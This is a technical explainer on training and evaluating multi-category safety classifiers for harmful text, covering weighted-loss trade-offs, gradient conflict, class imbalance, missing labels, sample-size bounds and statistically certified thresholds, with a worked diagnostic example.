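Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can exclude a good compromise. For example, suppose that one hypothetical model has losses of 0 for fraud and 1 for threats, a second has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 for both. No model dominates another. With a weight of $w$ on fraud and $1-w$ on threats, the weighted sums are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third model.

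Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that training with fixed task weights can miss balanced solutions, even in a linear network with one shared layer of $q$ units and a separate output for each of $k$ tasks. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its lowest training loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point, and training with any positive weights leads to it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete. For $q=1$ and $q=k-1$, the achievable losses form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and where two of them meet in a valley, there can be balanced solutions that no fixed weights produce.

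For $q=1$, fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks but rarely with many. In a simple random model, the probability falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, using networks with a single shared unit to predict three torques. They trained 100,000 networks, each with random weights on the three losses. Most of the solutions predicted only one or two of the torques well, which left a large gap in the middle of the Pareto front. MGDA found a balanced solution inside that gap.

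These findings don't contradict those of Xin and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues say they aren't trying to refute them. The translation experiments used pairs of tasks and large networks, whereas the proof concerns networks that are too narrow for their tasks, and the failure it describes at $q=1$ requires at least three tasks. A guard model with 14 categories has enough tasks, but its shared layers typically have hundreds or thousands of units, which is ample by the standard of the linear theory. It is unclear how far that theory applies to real networks, because they have to extract far more from a text than one number per category.

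An operator can also work around the gap by choosing between models at random. Hu and colleagues point out that this makes the front convex, so fixed weights can reach all of it. An even mix of the first two hypothetical models has a loss of 0.5 in both categories, which is better than the 0.6 that fixed weights could not reach. If each category has its own flag, the operator can instead run both models and take each flag from the model that is better at that category. This brings both losses to zero but doubles the computation.

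Another option is Chebyshev scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted gap between a loss and its best achievable value, instead of the weighted sum of the losses. With equal weights, it selects the balanced model because that model's largest gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the other two.

Either formula normally requires a new training run for every set of weights. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) describes MOSEL, a method that learns a range of trade-offs in one run. It draws random weights for each training batch and feeds them into the later layers of the network as an extra input. Those layers learn to adjust the output to the weights, while the earlier layers learn features that suit every weighting. After training, a developer can enter new weights and get a different balance without retraining.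 The theory guarantees only Pareto stationarity, so the learned trade-offs may fall some way short of the best achievable ones. With 14 categories, random draws would also sample the possible weightings sparsely.

### Conflict as a predictor

Even if the remedies add little, the amount of conflict might still predict which categories will perform worse. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tested this by counting conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training. Models with very many conflicts usually performed badly, especially early in training. Below that level, the count was a poor guide to performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling.

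The number of conflicting gradients depended heavily on the learning rate and, where the researchers varied it, on the batch size. Network size had less effect, although larger networks gained more from joint training. Conflict and interference therefore didn't rise and fall together, which casts some doubt on the idea that one causes the other.

Royer and colleagues also compared PCGrad and CAGrad with fixed weights. Their test most similar to a safety classifier used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels per image, which they grouped into eight tasks. A guard model likewise answers many yes/no questions about one input. With a six-layer network, average accuracy was 91.23% with equal weights, 91.18% with PCGrad, 91.27% with CAGrad and 91.28% with weights found by an automatic search. These differences are too small to give a developer a reason to prefer one method.

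In the other test, the network had to recognise objects in six styles of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. For the smaller of two networks, average accuracy was 46.8% with equal weights, 48.0% with searched weights, and 42.8% with either PCGrad or CAGrad. The comparison is a little unfair to PCGrad and CAGrad, which were not designed for one task in several styles. The searched weights raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4% but lowered it on sketches from 46.6% to 45.0%, so an operator with a limit for each category would have to search for weights that meet those limits.

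Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, found an even weaker link between gradient conflict and accuracy. They trained networks on groups of image classification tasks and varied which tasks shared a network with a target task. More conflict was associated with several signs of worse optimisation, such as a final solution where small changes to the weights sharply raise the loss, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the target task was identifying fish species, accuracy was highest when the network was also trained on the tasks whose gradients conflicted most with the target's.

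In these experiments, training 20 tasks in a shared network raised accuracy on fish by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy on fruit and vegetables by 8.8, compared with using separate networks. These differences appeared within the first few passes through the data, long before the training loss had levelled off. Interference between tasks can therefore be large even when gradient conflict does not predict it.

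### Interference without visible conflict

Tasks can interfere with each other even when their gradients show no conflict across the whole model. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing. When they trained it on all four together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular across the whole model. But within individual modules, some pairs of gradients consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed. The dot product of two gradients across the whole model is the sum of their dot products in each part, so a conflict in one layer and an agreement in another can cancel out.

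In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues trained the model on one subject after another. Its mathematics score reached 66.5, then fell to 59.9 after training on question answering and to 57.7 after creative writing. Briefly retraining the model on mathematics raised the score to 66.0 and changed its scores in the other subjects little. The earlier drop therefore looks like catastrophic forgetting rather than a conflict between the goals.

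Gradients can miss such damage because they describe only very small steps. Ding and colleagues split the change in the mathematics loss into a gradient term and a curvature term. Near the end of mathematics training, the gradient is close to zero, so the gradient term is small in every direction, but the curvature term can still be large. With a loss of $x^2$, for example, the gradient at zero is zero, but a move to $x=0.5$ raises the loss to 0.25.

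### Harm categories in image generation

No published study appears to measure gradient conflict between harm categories in a text safety classifier. It is unknown whether the gradients for fraud and weapons conflict, in which layers, or whether any conflict affects either category's error rates. The closest evidence on harm categories comes from steering image generators after training.

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied a safeguard for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. At each step, the safeguard calculates the direction in which a list of harmful keywords would push the image, and pushes the other way. Developers usually combine the keywords for all categories into one list, which gives a single direction. The paper compared this with steering away from fewer categories, using 500 sexual and 500 violent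 prompts. The table shows the share of harmful images.

| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, adding the other six categories to the steering raised the share of harmful outputs from 3.2% to 48.8%, which removed most of the protection. The effect was much smaller on violent prompts, where steering away from hate and sexual content together worked better than steering away from either alone.

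The categories have compatible goals, since a picture of a bowl of fruit is free of nudity, violence and hate all at once. The 48.8% therefore doesn't prove that the goals conflict. The problem is that one push has to serve seven purposes. Averaging seven perpendicular pushes of equal strength would keep only a seventh of each. The safeguard derives its direction from the combined text instead of averaging, but Xiang and colleagues found a similar weakening. On sexual prompts, the combined direction retained little of the push away from sexual content.

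Two further results suggest that the main cause is how the categories are combined. When the researchers replaced the 20 default keywords with 42 more detailed ones, the share of harmful images from sexual prompts with all seven categories applied fell from 48.8% to 25.8%. Rewording the list could not have had that effect if the goals themselves conflicted. The researchers also built a version that, at each step, steers away from only the category that best matches the developing image. On the full benchmark that the prompts came from, this version reduced harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% with almost no change in the quality of ordinary images, but it took about 10 seconds per image instead of 4.

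Some real conflict between categories may remain. A prompt can be both sexual and violent, so steering away from one category at a time might let the other through. Xiang and colleagues don't report results for such prompts separately. The penalty for combining categories also persisted in a newer version of Stable Diffusion (18.2% against 7.8%) and in a different safeguard that edits the prompt's internal representation.

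A classifier with separate flags merges its categories into one direction only during training, when every category's loss contributes to the same update of the shared layers. It doesn't have to merge them when classifying a text. The image generator had 50 steps to produce a good picture, whereas training usually involves many thousands of updates, so there are far more opportunities to compensate for a step that neglected one category.

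## Scarce and unbalanced training data

Training can also fall short because some harm categories have very few examples. Of the roughly 97,000 prompts that da Cruz Filho and colleagues collected, 67.9% are safe and only about 1,300 concern self-harm. This shortage can make a classifier worsen on one category as it improves on another during training, but collecting more examples may solve the problem.

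### How a common category dominates the loss

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples, so each category counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 fraud texts and 100 requests for biological weapons, and training can reach one of two solutions. The table uses misses instead of the loss to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Fraud missed | Weapons missed | Total | Total with weapons counted 20 times |
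|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 500 (5%) | 50 (50%) | 550 | 1,500 |
| Second solution | 800 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 820 | 1,200 |

The first solution has the lower unweighted average error, although it misses half of the weapons requests. Giving weapons errors more than 10 times the weight of fraud errors favours the second solution, which catches 30 more weapons requests but misses 300 more fraud texts. Reweighting therefore moves errors from one category to the other.

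A developer can get a similar effect by resampling, which here means training the network on each weapons request 20 times as often. In a classifier with separate flags, this also affects the other categories. Each repeated weapons request is another example of text that isn't fraud, so fraud becomes a smaller share of the training examples and fraud scores tend to fall. Weighting only the weapons flag's loss avoids this side effect.

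Neither method adds information, since 100 requests shown 20 times are still only 100 different requests. If 30 of them happen to mention the same university course, the network may learn to treat the course name as a sign of danger, and repetition strengthens that mistake. With 2,000 different requests, the coincidence would probably fade. Training might then find a third solution that misses 5% of fraud and 20% of weapons requests, and the developer would no longer have to choose. Separate flags allow such a solution if each rate is achievable alone, but the network needs enough examples to learn it.

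### A reweighting test on a small model

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested what happens without weights. Their usual method multiplies the loss on texts that belong to category $k$ by

$$w_k = \min\!\left(12,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{texts outside category } k}{\text{texts in category } k}}\,\right).$$

On the full collection, this gives self-harm a weight of about 8.6. The square root and the cap of 12 keep the scarcest category from dominating training. The test used a network with about 4 million parameters, trained once with the weights and once without.

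| | With weights | Without weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on AILuminate prompts | 0.422 | 0.251 | −0.171 |
| Macro F1 on adversarial prompts | 0.534 | 0.391 | −0.143 |
| Self-harm F1 | 0.573 | 0.196 | −0.377 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 48.7% | 26.0% | −22.7 points |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% | −7.7 points |

The test set had 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, so with weights the network caught about 1,300 more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 46 more harmless ones. Without weights, it mostly predicted "safe", which explains both differences.

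This is a trade-off between misses and false alarms, and there is little sign of one between categories. The average of the seven F1 scores changed by 0.171, so their total changed by 1.20. No F1 score can change by more than 1, so self-harm alone can't account for the total, and the weights must also have helped the other six categories on average. One of the six could still have got worse, since only self-harm has a separate score in the test.

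A short calculation explains why the weights mainly affect false alarms. If a text belongs to a category with probability $p$, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

$$s = \frac{w p}{w p + 1 - p} .$$

This score passes the usual cutoff of 0.5 when $p$ is above $1/(1+w)$, or about 10% for a weight of 8.6. With unlimited capacity and data, the weight has the same effect as lowering the self-harm cutoff from 50% to about 10%, and the flags for other categories don't change.

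Both networks in the test used a cutoff of 0.5, so lowering the unweighted network's cutoffs might have given it much of the same improvement. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier examples, the unweighted network would have caught about 39% of harmful prompts at the weighted network's false-alarm rate. By that rough estimate, changing the cutoff would account for 13 of the 23 points, and better ranking of the texts for the other 10. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could have tuned the cutoffs for each category, but their development prompts included no harmless text, so tuning would have lowered the cutoffs without counting the extra false alarms.

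The test used one random seed and the neural network that needed the least compute in the study. A drop as large as 0.377 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a larger network pretrained on text might depend less on the weights.

### More examples for thin categories

In another run, da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept the weights and added about 22,000 prompts whose licences forbid commercial use. Self-harm F1 rose from 0.573 to 0.645 and the seven-category average on AILuminate barely changed, which is consistent with extra data helping the weak category without hurting the others. But false alarms rose from 16.7% to 19.3%. The self-harm gain may also be largely chance, because removing some label corrections aimed at other problems raised the same score by 0.049.

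The added prompts were a general mix, so this did not test collecting data for one weak category. To expand the data for a weak category, da Cruz Filho and colleagues recommend paraphrasing existing examples or generating new ones. They advise against translating examples into another language and back because this tends to remove the harmful intent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a predecessor of HaloGuard 2.0 that relies on generated data. Its developers divided their policies into 2,940 subcategories and set a target number of examples for each. They repeat examples in subcategories that have too few, and can generate more for particular combinations of topic, phrasing and level of detail. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, including translations and disguised versions, an average of about 430 per subcategory.

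The developers also pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and much of their vocabulary. For example, they match a request for help committing arson with a question about how investigators detect it. Adding only arson requests could teach the network to treat "accelerant" as a sign of danger, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. The pairs encourage the network to rely on intent instead.

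The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. Those benchmarks only separate safe from unsafe, so they don't show whether the model now does as well on subcategories with few training examples as on the others.

Extra data can also cause new conflicts. An early version of HaloGuard's training set included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then added harmless translations, which grew to 65.6% of the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English. They next limited each subcategory to eight examples per language, except English, which helped reduce the share of harmless translations to 44.7%. Developers who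 add data for one category therefore need to recheck the others, even if they haven't removed any existing examples.

### When a blank label means "unknown"

A category can be short of correct labels even if the dataset contains plenty of texts that belong in it. Annotators often record only the most obvious violation and leave the other categories blank. If the developer treats each blank as "absent", the classifier learns to miss the less obvious harms in texts that contain several.

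Suppose 1,000 similar scam messages violate the rules on both fraud and illegal activities, but annotators record only fraud for 700 of them and only illegal activities for the other 300. A network that learns these labels perfectly gives such messages scores of 0.7 for fraud and 0.3 for illegal activities. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flags all of them for fraud and none for illegal activities. If the annotators had preferred the other label, the result would be reversed. The two categories appear to compete, although every message should be flagged for both. A larger model, or one trained on more data with the same missing labels, would learn the same wrong scores.

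The data of da Cruz Filho and colleagues may be missing many second labels. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe prompts in their commercially usable data carry two labels, because the guard model that labelled them almost always assigned only one category. In the GuardZoo conversations, more than a third of unsafe items violate several categories. The two datasets differ in content and in how finely they divide harms, but such a large gap suggests that labels are missing. The test prompts also have only one label each, so correctly finding a second violation lowers a classifier's F1 score.

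A simple correction is to leave blanks out of the loss. If $M$ is the set of text and category pairs with a known label, the network minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,k)\in M}\Big[\,y_{ik}\log s_{ik} + (1-y_{ik})\log(1-s_{ik})\Big],$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the score of text $i$ for category $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the text belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. In the scam example, the flag for illegal activities would then learn from 300 positive labels and no false negative ones.

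This correction goes too far if harmful texts have only positive labels. The training data for the self-harm flag would include self-harm texts as positives and safe texts as negatives, but no fraud texts marked "not self-harm". The classifier could then do well in training by raising the self-harm flag for any harmful text.

For Iris Content Guard, Ovalle and colleagues treated only some missing labels as negative. They marked safe texts as negative in all 14 categories and gave each harmful text at most one explicit negative label, which they call a "far zero". The far zero must be in a category that rarely occurs with any of the text's labelled categories. A fraud text can therefore be a negative example for an unrelated harm but not for illegal activities, which often accompany fraud. The researchers excluded all other missing labels from the loss.

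They also capped the number of far zeros in each category at its number of positive examples. If a category had 500 positives among 30,000 harmful texts, treating blanks as "absent" would add 29,500 negatives, but the cap limits this to 500. Safe texts still count as negatives, so the cap reduces the imbalance but doesn't eliminate it.

This method provides little direct evidence for telling related categories apart, because a fraud text is never a negative example for illegal activities. Ovalle and colleagues partly fill this gap by adding 106,978 records that larger models labeled with a probability for each category. They mainly compare their model with other open models, so the detection results given earlier can't show how much the far zeros contributed.

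### Uneven scores and missing data

*Poly-Guard*, a benchmark of 19 guard models, found that under Instagram's policies the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. It attributes such gaps to developers underrepresenting some risks when they build their models.

Base rates probably don't explain the gap, because the benchmark pairs unsafe examples with safe ones. On a balanced set, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, so an average of 0.273 means most models rarely flag identity misrepresentation. If 70% of their flags were correct, which is about the average for social media, an F1 of 0.273 would mean they catch only 17% of the unsafe examples.

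A shortage of training examples could explain the low F1 scores on identity misrepresentation, but so could several other things. Many guard models follow policies that don't prohibit it, so they may be applying their own rules correctly. A message from someone claiming to be a doctor can also look the same whether or not the claim is true, and more training data wouldn't help a model tell the difference. The models' thresholds may also be too high for this category. F1 doesn't measure how many examples a model trained on, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

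Changes between versions are slightly more informative. From the first to the fourth Llama Guard, F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, so the early failure wasn't inherent in the category. Average F1 across 23 Instagram categories also rose, from 0.294 to 0.605. F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, but a drop this small could have many causes.

### How many examples are enough

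Learning theory can estimate how much the need for data grows with the number of groups a predictor must serve. Multi-group learning, introduced earlier, asks one predictor to do nearly as well on every group as the best member of a class $\mathcal{H}$ does on that group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that the necessary number of random examples is about

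$$n \approx \frac{d_G + d_H + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The number $d_H$ measures the flexibility of the predictors in $\mathcal{H}$. It is their VC dimension, the largest number of items that they can divide into harmful and harmless in every possible way. The VC dimension of the collection of groups is $d_G$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the method fails. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits each group's extra error multiplied by the group's share of all items. Under mild conditions on the two classes, no method can manage with substantially fewer examples, even with unlimited computing power.

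The two dimensions add instead of multiplying, and a list of $K$ groups has a $d_G$ of at most $\log_2 K$. Going from 14 groups to 28 therefore raises the upper limit on $d_G$ by only one. For linear predictors with 1,000 features, $d_H$ is about 1,000, so the extra groups hardly change the sum.

Rare groups matter much more. Because $\varepsilon$ multiplies a group's extra error by its share, a loose tolerance lets a rare group do very badly. To keep the extra error within every group below $\varepsilon$, when the rarest has a share $\gamma$ of all items, the general method needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. A group 100 times rarer would then require 10,000 times as many. Okoroafor proves a better guarantee when each item belongs to at most $k$ groups and the predictor can list them:

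$$n \approx \frac{d_H + \log(k/\delta)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma$ gives the expected number of examples from the rarest group, which no longer depends on how rare the group is. For a group 100 times rarer, a developer needs 100 times as much random traffic but about the same number of examples from that group. Finding or writing those examples directly might avoid the need to collect that much traffic. However, the theorem assumes random examples, and written ones may differ from what real users send.

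Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, give a separate bound for each group. For a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors and a finite set $\mathcal{G}$ of groups, the extra error in group $g$ is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{n\,P(g)}} ,$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the numbers of predictors and groups, and $P(g)$ is the group's share of all items. The denominator is the expected number of training examples in the group. With a million predictors, going from 14 groups to 28 raises this bound by 2%, while having a tenth as many examples in a group more than triples it.

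The square root disappears for some groups, so 100 times as many examples reduce the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. One sufficient condition is that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the best possible classifier for the group and no text in the group has a probability of harm close to 50%. The painkiller question, with a probability of 2%, is compatible with this condition, but a group with many texts near 50% would not meet it and might need far more data. The method of Sun and colleagues gives each group the faster rate where it applies, even if nobody knows in advance which groups qualify.

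### What the bounds mean for a longer list of categories

Like the fairness theorems, these results apply to harm categories if we treat each text-category pair as an item and the category as its group. If every text is labeled for every category, adding a fifteenth category adds items without taking examples from the other 14. The bound for each existing category then rises only through the logarithm.

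However, these bounds limit a category's total error rate, which combines misses and false alarms, rather than its miss rate. If 0.01% of texts are biological weapons requests, a classifier that never flags them misses every one but is wrong on only 0.01% of texts. To keep the extra miss rate below 10 percentage points, the bound on extra error would have to be 0.001% or lower. Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.001% requires a million times as many examples at the ordinary rate, or a thousand times as many at the faster one. Treating the weapons requests as a separate group would not solve this, because the classifier can't identify that group in advance.

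The bounds also measure error relative to the best predictor in a chosen class, so a classifier can come close to that predictor and still exceed the operator's error limit. Like the earlier multi-group results, they don't cover a single network of fixed size.

Adding a category creates a trade-off between categories if the developer can pay for only a fixed number of labels. Dividing those labels evenly among 15 categories instead of 14 leaves each existing category with about 7% fewer labels and raises its error bound by roughly 4% at the ordinary 1/√n rate. Paying for one more label per text would avoid that loss.

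## How to find the cause of a trade-off in a given classifier

Scarce data, a small network, vague labels and a limit on blocks shared across categories can each cause a classifier to miss too much harmful content in one category. A developer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time, starting with changes that need no retraining, and checking which change fixes the problem.

### An invented case

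Suppose a chat service has one flag for cyber misuse and one for self-harm, and either flag is enough to block a text. The operator wants each flag to miss at most 10% of its category, and the two together to block at most 1% of harmless texts. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both flags, the classifier misses 9% of cyber misuse and 31% of self-harm, and blocks exactly 1% of harmless texts. Lowering both cutoffs breaks the 1% limit, so the classifier seems to meet its cyber target only by missing its self-harm target.

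The tests are easy to compare by the share of harmless texts that set off each flag when its miss rate is brought down to 10%. In this case no harmless text sets off both flags, so the targets can be met when the two shares add up to 1% or less.

### Separate thresholds and a higher joint limit

The cyber flag misses slightly less than the 10% allowed. Raising its cutoff until it misses exactly 10% cuts its false alarms from 0.8% to 0.7% of harmless texts. Letting the self-harm flag raise that many more false alarms reduces its misses from 31% to 26%. The common cutoff is therefore only part of the problem, since otherwise self-harm misses would have fallen to 10%.

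Using one threshold for all categories sometimes causes most of the trade-off. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies language models that call software tools, where a rare part of the call carries a high risk. Four ways of setting a single threshold either exceeded the 1% target for violations in that part, with rates of up to 21.2%, or left one model with a utility of 0.4%. Certifying the risky part directly kept violations at 0.3% or less, though utility was only 9% to 15%.

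The developer then temporarily drops the 1% limit and lowers the self-harm cutoff until that flag misses only 10%. At that cutoff, the self-harm flag raises false alarms on 1.8% of harmless texts, and the two flags together raise them on 2.5%. The self-harm flag would break the limit even with the cyber flag switched off, so the self-harm score has a problem of its own, which sharing the limit makes worse. If the self-harm flag had raised false alarms on only 0.8% of harmless texts, each flag would have fit within the limit alone but the two together would not, and a milder action for one category could have ended the conflict.

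### Specialists, loss weights and model size

Next, the developer trains a specialist model for each category, with the same network size and texts as the shared model. The cyber specialist does no better than the shared model. The self-harm specialist needs a false-alarm rate of 1.4% on harmless texts, compared with 1.8% for the shared model. Retraining the shared model with five different random seeds gives rates between 1.7% and 1.9%, so the specialist's improvement is probably not luck. Training on cyber misuse interferes with detecting self-harm, but removing that interference isn't enough.

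Varying the loss weights shows whether the original weights were a poor choice. Doubling the weight on self-harm lowers the self-harm flag's requirement to 1.5% and raises the cyber flag's to 0.8%. Doubling it again gives 1.4% and 1.1%, a total of 2.5%, which is no better than the original. The two categories compete inside this network, and no weighting brings the total close to 1%.

A shared model four times as large needs 0.6% for cyber misuse and 1.3% for self-harm. A self-harm specialist of that size also needs 1.3%, so the interference is gone and limited capacity probably caused it. If the larger shared model had still done worse than the specialist, the developer would have looked at the training method instead, starting with the learning rate.

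### Data, labels and context

The larger model still fails, and a learning curve helps to show whether more data would fix it. The developer trains it on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 self-harm examples, and the false alarms it needs fall from 1.9% to 1.5% to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues fit such curves with

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ is the level that remains with unlimited data. Here the fit gives $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.1\%$. Each quadrupling of the data halves the distance to 1.1%, so even endless data of the same kind would leave the self-harm flag above the limit.

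That forecast is uncertain because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three such points, and Chen and colleagues warn that the final level is hard to estimate from samples of practical size. The developer tests the forecast by collecting 32,000 examples, and the requirement falls to 1.2%, matching the forecast.

Experts then recheck the test labels. At the current cutoff the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 self-harm texts, and the experts decide that 30 of those are song lyrics or news reports that the policy allows. The classifier therefore misses 70 of 970, or 7%. The developer can raise the cutoff until misses return to 10%, which reduces the false alarms to 0.7%. The experts should also recheck a random sample of the texts the classifier caught, without knowing its decisions, because rechecking only the misses can only make the classifier look better.

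Each flag now fits within the 1% limit by itself, but together they need 1.3%. This is the first failure that is purely a trade-off between the categories, and it is caused by the shared limit. The operator could remove the trade-off by responding to self-harm flags with a support message instead of a block. The developer instead gives the model the earlier messages in each conversation, which reduces the self-harm requirement to 0.3%.

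| Version | Cyber misuse | Self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, separate thresholds | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Two specialists of the same size | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Original size, best loss weights | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Shared model four times as large | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Larger model with four times the self-harm data | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| The same, with corrected test labels | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
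| The same, with earlier messages | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The last version meets every target. It would have been better to recheck 100 labels before training a larger model, since rechecking takes far fewer resources. Chen and colleagues suggest deciding what context to add by grouping the cases and looking for groups where errors concentrate. For example, if most of the remaining self-harm errors were short questions about medicines, that would suggest adding the earlier conversation.

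### What success and failure prove

If the measured rates are accurate, the seventh classifier proves that both targets can be met for this traffic and this input. A developer who had concluded from the first six versions that no classifier could meet both would have been wrong. A hundred failed models would be better evidence than six, but they might all share a fault, such as training labels from the same source.

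Proving that targets are incompatible requires showing that no classifier reading the same input can meet them all. This is sometimes possible when harmful and harmless texts are identical. In the earlier example, some weapons and self-harm requests were word for word the same as harmless questions, so no classifier could catch every request of both kinds while blocking at most 1% of harmless texts.

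Similar texts don't support the same proof, because a classifier might be able to tell them apart by a single word. Tian and Feng's dual test can also prove infeasibility for single-label classifiers, but when it uses estimated probabilities, its result is reliable only if the model fits well and the sample is large.

If human reviewers can't meet all the targets, that doesn't prove the targets are incompatible either, because a model can be more accurate than its annotators. If the labels come from later events, such as a confirmed attack from the same account, the model can learn signs that no reviewer knows about. But if reviewers who see only the text can meet all the targets, the text contains enough information, and the trade-off must come from the model or its training.

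### How many examples a target needs

A classifier can also meet its target without the operator being able to show it. Suppose its true FNR is $p$ and the operator tests it on $m$ randomly drawn texts from the category. The chance that it misses none of them is $(1-p)^m$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the operator needs enough texts that a classifier with an FNR of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

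$$0.99^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1 ,$$

which means 299 texts. Solving the same equation for $p$ gives the upper bound after $m$ texts without a miss:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/m} .$$

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had 76 AILuminate prompts on harmful advice. With that many texts, the bound is 3.9%, so even a perfect score could not verify a 1% target. Three misses would be enough to show that the classifier fails the target, because a classifier with an FNR of 1% would miss three or more of the 76 only 4% of the time. One or two misses would not show whether the classifier meets the target.

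Each miss raises the number of texts needed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the share of attacks a guard misses. This method extends the calculation to any number of misses. For a 1% target, it requires 473 texts if the classifier misses one and 628 if it misses two. A classifier that meets the target can still fail a small test, since one with a true FNR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 texts without a miss.

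For 14 categories, the number depends on the claim. If the operator wants 14 separate bounds with at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong, the Bonferroni correction allows each one a chance of $0.05/14 = 0.36\%$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/14)}{\ln 0.99} = 560.7 ,$$

or 561 texts per category and 7,854 in all. An operator who only wants to say that all 14 targets are met, and will say nothing if any category fails its test, can manage with 299 each. That claim is false only if some category breaks its target, and such a category has at most a 5% chance of passing.

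Finding the texts may be the hardest part. If requests for biological weapons make up 0.01% of traffic, a random sample needs about three million texts to contain 299 of them. Labelling only the texts the classifier flags would take less work, but would leave out the requests it misses.

Published tests are often much smaller. In one legal part of *Poly-Guard*, the reported false-positive rates are consistent with a test set of only 40 harmless items, five or ten per category. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail has a false-positive rate of zero in three of the six categories, but with five items, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, which guarantees no misses on those texts. With 100 such texts, the true false-negative rate could still be about 3%.

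### Choosing thresholds with a stated confidence

Developers usually try many thresholds and keep the one that looks best. For example, *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100 and, by default, uses the threshold with the highest F1 on a small validation set. The chosen threshold may score well partly by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that accounts for this.

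Learn Then Test treats each candidate setting as guilty until the data clear it. Its null hypothesis is that the setting breaks the limit. The p-value is at most 5% in no more than 5% of samples if that hypothesis is true. For a limit on misses, it can be the chance of seeing so few misses if the true FNR were exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the developer has 500 held-out self-harm texts:

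| Cutoff | Misses | Observed FNR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 4.4% | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6.0% | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 7.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 9.0% | 0.25 |

The developer fixes the testing order in advance, starting with the most cautious cutoff, and stops at the first p-value above 0.05. Cutoffs up to 0.3 pass. The cutoff of 0.4 fails even though its observed FNR is below 10%, because a flag with a true FNR of 10% would produce an observed FNR this low a quarter of the time. Testing in a fixed order needs no Bonferroni correction, because the procedure can approve a bad cutoff only if it approves the first bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

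Without a good order for the tests, the correction can greatly increase the number of examples needed. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, divides its 5% significance level among 315 candidate rules. At the resulting level, showing that an error rate is below 1% would take 871 examples without a mistake, instead of 299 at the 5% level.

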